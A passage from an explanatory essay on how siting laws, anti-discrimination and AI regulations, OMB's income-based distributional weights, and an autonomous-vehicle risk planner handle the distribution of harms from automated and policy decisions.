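The law also doesn't apply to decisions that don't need a permit. Software could send more computing to a region and make an existing power plant there run longer, within its permitted limits, without triggering a review. Decisions about whose power to cut or which factory to inspect don't trigger a review either.

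### Objections

Businesses say the rules drive away investment. After the January ruling, the New Jersey Business and Industry Association said the rules have had "a chilling effect", and the scrap recyclers called them an "existential threat" in their petition to the Supreme Court, as Inside Climate News reported. These claims come from interested parties, but the state hasn't measured the cost either. NJDEP said in 2022 that it couldn't estimate what compliance would cost, according to ENR, a construction trade magazine.

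The challengers had a better argument about jobs. Unemployment is one of the 26 stressors, so a lack of jobs can help make a community overburdened, but a company can't get an exception by offering jobs there. NJDEP replied that promises of local hiring are hard to measure and enforce, and that the jobs may go to people who live elsewhere. The Appellate Division found this reasonable. Residents therefore can't use the exception to knowingly accept a facility in return for work, although NJDEP may consider local support for a project that meets an essential need.

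Displacement is a problem if facilities move to places like D, but it serves the law's purpose if they move to places like B. Nobody seems to have shown which is more common. Boundaries make the problem worse, as they did in the studies that counted people near hazardous waste sites by tract. The law wouldn't apply to a facility built across the street from an overburdened community, in an inhabited block group that just misses the thresholds, even if the wind carried its fumes into the community. NJDEP has closed part of this gap by covering facilities in uninhabited block groups that border a community's residential areas. That rule is one of the provisions before the Supreme Court.

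The cut-offs are also crude. A community slightly above the median for 14 stressors counts as worse off than one far above it for 12, so the method discards even more information than CalEnviroScreen's percentiles do. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, called New Jersey's approach "arbitrary and simplistic" and objected that it can't be used to show which stressor causes which illness. The second point is true, but the count was designed to compare places, and requiring proof of what caused each illness would rule out almost every permit refusal. A stronger complaint is that a difference of one stressor can decide whether a facility gets built.

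### Rules on discrimination and automated decisions

Other governments have approached the problem through discrimination law, AI regulation or duties on public bodies. Their rules cover more kinds of decision than New Jersey's siting law, but most leave out either poverty or physical hazards.

| Rule | Poverty | Physical hazards | Private optimisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey siting law | Yes | Yes, from eight types of facility | Yes, through permits |
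| New Jersey anti-discrimination rules | Only source of income, in housing | Rarely | Yes |
| Colorado AI law | No | Rarely | Yes |
| EU indirect-discrimination law | No | Sometimes, through a service | Yes |
| EU impact assessment | Possibly | Rarely | Some |
| Scottish and Welsh duty | Yes | Yes, in strategic decisions | No |

New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate-impact rules in December 2025 under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The rules expressly cover automated decisions, so an employer or landlord can't escape liability by saying that software made the choice. They apply to private companies and don't depend on the federal rules that Washington is repealing. However, they cover areas such as jobs, housing and credit, so they may not protect a landfill's neighbours, who are usually not its tenants, employees or customers. Poverty isn't a protected ground,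 though landlords can't discriminate against tenants for paying with lawful income such as a housing voucher.

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions about individuals, including decisions on health care, housing and insurance. It would probably have covered a score used to allocate extra medical care, but it would not have covered software used to choose a site for an incinerator. The protected grounds included race and limited proficiency in English, but not income. The legislature delayed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027. The replacement relies mainly on telling people about automated decisions and letting them ask for corrections and human review.

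EU law bans indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. In a 2015 case, *CHEZ*, the EU's Court of Justice considered an electricity company that, to prevent tampering, had put meters six or seven metres up on poles in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town but at about head height elsewhere. The woman who complained was not Roma, but the court held that she could rely on the ban because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours. That reasoning suits harms to a whole neighbourhood. The ban applies to services such as electricity, so it might cover a biased plan for power cuts, but probably not the siting of a landfill, which provides no service to the people beside it. It also does not cover disadvantage based on poverty alone.

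The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, which sets out who a high-risk system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. The requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An assessment could consider poor people, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars discrimination based on property. But the Act exempts systems that help run electricity, gas and water supplies, and siting software isn't on its high-risk list. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules from August of that year to December 2027.

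The UK's Equality Act 2010 requires listed public bodies in Scotland (since 2018) and Wales (since 2021) to consider how their strategic decisions could reduce inequalities caused by socio-economic disadvantage. A council planning where its waste will go over the next 20 years would have to consider poorer neighbourhoods, whether or not it used an optimiser, but it could still choose the cheapest site. The duty doesn't apply to private companies. If a council ignores it, residents can't claim damages, but a court can review the decision.

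## Stating the weights: the US rule on distribution in cost-benefit analysis

The Scottish and Welsh duty requires councils to consider poorer residents, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give those residents' losses. A government could set that weight as a number and include it in the objective. Between November 2023 and February 2025, the US government invited its agencies to use such weights when they compared the costs and benefits of new rules. The analysts were people, but the formula is simple enough for an optimiser to use directly.

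### How the weights worked

Before a US agency issues a major regulation, it normally estimates whether the benefits exceed the costs, following instructions in Circular A-4 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The traditional method adds up everyone's gains and losses in dollars. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) pointed out that this method already uses weights, since it gives every dollar a weight of one no matter who gains or loses it.

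The 2023 revision offered an alternative based on diminishing marginal utility, the idea that an extra dollar does more good for someone who has few of them. Analysts would sort people into income groups, work out each group's net benefit in dollars, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. The weight was

w = (y / y_median)^(−1.4)

where y is the group's median income, after taxes and government benefits, and y_median is the national median. The exponent means that when someone's income is 1% higher, an extra dollar is worth about 1.4% less to them. The table compares OMB's exponent with two others.

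| Group's income | Weight, exponent of 0 | Weight, exponent of −1 | Weight, exponent of −1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the median | 1 | 4 | 6.96 |
| Half the median | 1 | 2 | 2.64 |
| The median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the median | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Four times the median | 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

An exponent of zero gives the traditional method. Agencies could choose whether to use the weights. If they did, they could present the weighted total as their main estimate or as a supplement, but they had to show the traditional total too. OMB told them not to make the weighted total their main estimate if it was less informative than the traditional one, which could happen when an agency had poor data on who would gain and who would lose.

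Suppose two towns each want a flood wall that costs $10m, and taxpayers with median incomes would pay for both.

| Town | Losses prevented | Losses prevented, weighted | Passes without weights | Passes with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes twice the median | $12m | $4.5m | Yes | No |
| Incomes half the median | $6m | $15.8m | No | Yes |

The weights reverse both decisions. But if the poorer town's residents had to pay for their own wall, the $10m cost would count as $26.4m and the wall would again fail the cost-benefit test. OMB stressed that the incomes of those who bear the costs can change the result as much as the incomes of those who benefit.

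Communities that want federal money for projects such as flood defences use software from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to show that the benefits justify the cost. FEMA put income weights into this software, having worked on them with OMB since February 2022 (*Interim Distributional Weights Methodology Report*, 2024). FEMA's *Distributional Weights Methodology Report* (2024) describes how the software found each building's census block group and multiplied the building's replacement value by a weight based on income there. The software scored projects that people had proposed and did not search for the best one. Like other area-based measures, the weights could miss poor households in better-off block groups.

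Few agencies had time to use the weights in regulations. The first weighted analysis in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, appeared in 2024. A former Food and Drug Administration analyst who worked on it describes the method in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025).

### Why OMB left deaths out

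OMB told agencies not to apply the weights to the value of a statistical life if they used the same value for everyone. Richer people are willing to pay more to reduce their risk of death, but using a single value already prevents their deaths from counting for more, so adding weights would adjust for income twice.

The table shows this for a national value of $12m, on OMB's assumption that willingness to pay rises by 1.4% for each 1% rise in income.

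| Victim's income | Value from own willingness to pay | That value, weighted | Flat $12m, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the median | $4.5m | $12m | $31.7m |
| Twice the median | $31.7m | $12m | $4.5m |

In the third column, the weights cancel the effect of income, which gives $12m for both people. In the last column, the analyst starts from the flat value and still weights it, so the poorer person's death counts seven times as much as the richer person's.

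The two effects cancel only if the same exponent applies to both, which is doubtful. The Department of Transportation estimated in 2008 that willingness to pay rises by about 0.55% for each 1% rise in income, not 1.4%. At 0.55%, weighting each group's own willingness to pay gives $21.6m for the poorer person and $6.7m for the richer one. By OMB's own logic, a flat value would then give the poor too little weight, unless 1.4 is too high. OMB could still defend the flat value by arguing that all lives should count equally, but that is a different principle from the diminishing value of a dollar.

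Leaving deaths out also limits the weights' effect on where dangerous facilities are built. In the first siting example, the facility was cheaper in the poorer neighbourhood, B, even when every death was valued at $3m. The only harm in that example was death, so OMB's weights would have left the facility in B. They would have made a difference only if the analysis had also counted losses such as medical bills, missed wages or falling house prices. Avoided deaths make up most of the dollar benefits of federal air-pollution rules, so the weights would not have applied to the largest benefit in those analyses.

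### The withdrawal

Many specialists in cost-benefit analysis disliked the weights, and all the past presidents of the field's professional society signed a letter opposing them. In comments on the draft, the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) warned that the new circular might not last if people thought it favoured one administration's policies, and that regulatory analysis could suffer.

The 2023 circular lasted about 15 months. An order by President Trump, published in the Federal Register on 6 February 2025, directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. Two months later, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked a companion circular on spending programmes, which had contained the same weights, and restored its 1992 version. That removed the guidance FEMA had cited for its own weights.

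The second revocation also raised the discount rate, which reduces the present value of later benefits. FEMA's rate went from 3.1% to 7%, according to ASFPM's *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects*. Preventing $1m of flood damage 50 years from now is worth about $217,000 today at 3.1%, but only about $34,000 at 7%. A change like this can make a poor town's flood wall fail the cost-benefit test even if nobody mentions income.

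Agencies now count every dollar equally again. The 2003 circular asks them to describe separately how benefits and costs fall on different groups. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines*, they rarely did so when the circular was last in force.

The February order also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and it required the total extra cost of new rules in the 2025 financial year to be well below zero. Only costs count toward that limit, so a rule that costs $1m and prevents $50m of harm uses as much of the allowance as one that costs $1m and prevents nothing.

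Some benefits are now missing from the totals, such as the health gains from cleaner air that the EPA has stopped pricing. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, argues more generally that agencies are overlooking key benefits of the rules they are repealing. Income weights couldn't fix this, because a weight such as 2.64 can only multiply benefits that have been counted.

The White House still requires cost-benefit analysis. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who want rules on taxes and benefits to be exempt from this requirement. An unweighted total is an especially poor guide to such rules because if a rule moves $100 from one person to another, the total is zero regardless of which of them is poor.

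### A vehicle planner with stated weights

Engineers have also built rules for distributing risk into software that controls physical danger. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a planner for self-driving vehicles and tested it in simulation. At each step, the planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each one poses to every road user, and picks the path that minimises a cost function.

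Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely injury, on a scale from 0 to 1. The injury estimate depends on factors such as mass, speed and angle of impact, and it treats pedestrians and cyclists differently from people in vehicles. Geisslinger and his colleagues deliberately left out age, gender and damage to property. The risk part of the cost is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

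| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| J_B | Average risk across all road users |
| J_E | Average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| J_M | The worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that reduces its influence |
| J_R | The risk to people who are partly responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule |
| w_B, w_E, w_M | The weights |

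Normally the planner adds the costs of delay and discomfort to this. It also has a maximum acceptable risk, and takes a path above that limit only if it has no valid alternative. In that case, it ignores delay and discomfort.

Suppose the vehicle can squeeze past a cyclist or swing wide toward an oncoming car. The risks are in millionths.

| Path | Passenger | Car driver | Cyclist | J_B | J_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
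| Squeeze past | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Swing wide | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

A planner that minimised only total risk would squeeze past, because the average risk on that path is 3, compared with 4 on the wide path. With equal weights on average risk and equality, the two paths score 7 and 4, where lower is better, so the planner swings wide. It switches to the wide path when the weight on equality exceeds a quarter of the weight on average risk. Equality alone would be a bad objective, because a path that gave everyone a risk of 50 would also score zero on J_E. Some of the fairness rules for power cuts had the same problem.

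Geisslinger and colleagues gave the ethical planner's principles equal weights and ran it through 2,000 scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own vehicle, and a standard one that ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, because most of the others were close to zero. The risk to the planner's own vehicle was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less risk. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in vehicles, because a collision hurts them more.

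The simulated crashes mostly fitted this pattern, but the benefit for pedestrians and cyclists was less clear. Their total injuries were similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the paper attributes to imperfect risk estimates and a small number of accidents. The simulated traffic couldn't react to the vehicle, so the tests left out J_R.

The planner divides risk among the people on one stretch of road. It has no information about their income or race, and it doesn't decide which neighbourhoods get the traffic. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can switch between different road users' points of view when minimising risk. It also deals with people on the road, not where they live.

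### What explicit weights make possible

In their 2018 article *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An investigator can rerun an algorithm with one thing changed, as residents could in the waste-depot example, but can't do the same with a manager, who may not know what drove the decision. This works only if the owner keeps the data and the model and has to hand them over, so Kleinberg and his colleagues want the law to require both.

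A stranger can find a mistake in the vehicle planner by reading its formula, but couldn't find a human driver's similar attitude to jaywalkers that way. Geisslinger and colleagues intended the planner never to endanger someone at fault for no benefit. But in the 2022 paper, J_B is an average and J_R is a plain sum. With four road users, a person who is 50% responsible adds a quarter of their risk to the cost through J_B and removes half of it through J_R. If the other terms don't change, the planner would score better by putting that person in more danger. Dividing J_R by the number of road users fixes the mistake.

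Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller made a related point in *Science* in 2020. Politicians often keep a policy's goals vague so that people who disagree can all support it. An optimiser needs a precise goal, so someone has to decide how much of one aim to give up for another. Coyle and Weller value this clarity but recognise that it exposes conflicts that the vagueness had hidden.

In a 2016 overview of distributional weights, the law professor Matthew Adler explains how to derive them from a stated moral view. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total of well-being, would use weights like OMB's, which reflect only how much more a dollar adds to a poor person's well-being. A prioritarian, who thinks an improvement of the same size matters more when it goes to someone badly off, would use steeper weights. Using a weight of one for everybody also needs a reason, though in practice people rarely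 ask for it.

### Tragic choices

Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt gave the classic argument for keeping some allocations obscure in their 1978 book *Tragic Choices*. When a society can't save everyone, any rule for choosing whom to save will conflict with something its members care about, such as the belief that life is priceless or that people are equal. Societies therefore often prefer methods that hide the choice, and change methods when people begin to see through them. On this view, publishing a weight for each income group might damage a shared belief in equality without saving anyone.

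Kidney dialysis was one of Calabresi and Bobbitt's main examples. In the 1960s a committee in Seattle chose which patients would get a scarce machine, partly by judging their worth to the community. Publicity about the committee caused outrage, and in 1972 Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it. This supports Calabresi and Bobbitt's claim that people find such choices intolerable when they see them. But it also suggests that making the choices visible can help, since the public responded by paying for more machines.

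The argument for obscurity is weaker when the people who lose can't tell that anyone made a choice. A patient who doesn't get a machine at least knows it, but someone who lives beside a power plant probably doesn't know that it runs longer because software sent computing there. Obscurity then spares everyone else's feelings but leaves that person worse off.

### Redistributing through taxes instead

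Many economists who care about poverty still oppose the weights, because they think cash would help poor households more. Suppose a flood would cost a household with half the median income $100,000. Under OMB's formula, the government could spend up to $264,000 of median-income taxpayers' money to prevent it. If the government instead gave the household $150,000 and let the flood happen, the household would be $50,000 better off than if the flood had been prevented, and the taxpayers could save up to $114,000. Weights can also act like a hidden income tax, because a household that earns more gets less protection.

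This is a good argument against overspending on a flood wall if someone will actually send people the money instead, but usually nobody will. An agency that writes pollution rules can't change tax rates, and Congress doesn't pass a tax cut for the people who lose from each regulation. *Efficiency vs Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis* argues that unweighted analysis of government spending can produce highly inequitable results that fail to maximise welfare. Taxes are also a poor way to compensate for local hazards, because two families with the same income pay the same tax even if only one of them lives beside a landfill.

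The tax argument is stronger against weights on money than against limits on danger. Cash can replace a sofa lost in the flood, but the argument would be much weaker if the flood were likely to drown someone.

### Punished for doing the sums

A company has another reason not to write down its objective. In 2000 the economist Kip Viscusi published an experiment in which several hundred people eligible for jury service read about a car maker that had sold a dangerous design. In some versions the company had compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save. Respondents punished the company more when it had done this analysis. They also tended to award higher damages when the company had used a higher value of life, perhaps because they started from that larger number.

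Real juries have reacted similarly. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9bn against General Motors over a fuel-tank fire, after hearing about an old company memo that valued each death in such fires at $200,000. A judge later cut the award to about $1.2bn.

This gives companies a bad incentive, because the legally safest course is to leave deaths out of the calculation. In the siting example, leaving them out put the facility in the poorer neighbourhood. Legislators could reduce the problem by protecting companies that record a careful analysis and use a reasonable value of life. The experiment compared analysis with no analysis, so it doesn't show how jurors would treat a company that had given extra weight to poor people's losses. US law mostly shields governments from punitive damages, so agencies face less risk than companies.

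Explicit weights carry some constitutional risk as well, but much less if they depend on income and not race.

### False precision

OMB chose the exponent of 1.4 by judgement, after considering several kinds of evidence that didn't agree. One review of published estimates arrived at 1.6. With an exponent of 1.4, a dollar lost by someone on a quarter of the median income counts nearly 50 times as much as a dollar lost by someone on four times the median, though most people would have trouble seeing this from the formula.

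Analysts can partly deal with this by showing the exponents at which the decision changes. Ignoring the minus sign, the poorer town's flood wall passes when the exponent is above about 0.74, and the richer town's passes only when it is below about 0.26. Between those figures, neither wall is worth building. A mayor can use that result without knowing whether the true figure is 1.4 or 1.6, because the poorer town's wall passes at both.

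Dropping the weights doesn't avoid the problem, because it sets the exponent to exactly zero, and hardly anyone believes that an extra $1,000 means as much to a millionaire as to a cleaner. The objection is stronger when applied to data. Before applying any weight, an agency has to know who will gain and who will pay, and a rule that raises a factory's costs may end up hurting its owners, workers or customers. If the agency guesses wrong, a weight of 2.64 multiplies the error too. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, discuss such modelling and data problems and call for model analyses that agencies could follow.

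### Who gets to choose

People may not be able to tell from a published objective how it will affect them. Residents might know that a waste authority minimises land costs plus expected legal costs, but they couldn't work out where the next depot will go without the authority's estimates of those costs for each site.

An agency could instead leave the objective unchanged and publish the effects. In *Advice on Guidance*, a peer review of the draft circular, Blomquist recommends basing the main estimate on conventional market values and showing net benefits for each group separately, so that decision-makers can weigh efficiency against distribution themselves. This doesn't require anyone to agree on an exponent, and it suits a regulation, which officials have months to consider. It works much less well for an optimiser that decides every few minutes where to send computing, because no official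 can review a table of effects before each decision. The operator has to settle the trade-off in advance, and if it doesn't state a weight, the software will use whatever weight the objective implies.

People can also see both the formula and its effects and still have no power over either. Californians who asked for different weights in CalEnviroScreen had to wait for another version. Geisslinger and colleagues want the weights in their planner to come from a social consensus among all road users, and they plan to study what users prefer. They also suggest that different countries, or even individuals, might want different settings. Individual choice would be risky because cyclists can't adjust the settings of the vehicles around them, and passengers, as Geisslinger and colleagues note, have an incentive to ride in vehicles that protect them at all costs.

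A vote on the weights has a similar weakness. In the wildfire example, the optimiser cut power to the small town of Ridge every day and spared Valley, which uses six times as much power. If Valley also has six times as many voters, the vote could easily leave Ridge without power for all ten days. Ridge would do better with a limit on how many days in a row any town can lose power, and it would need to secure that limit before the vote.
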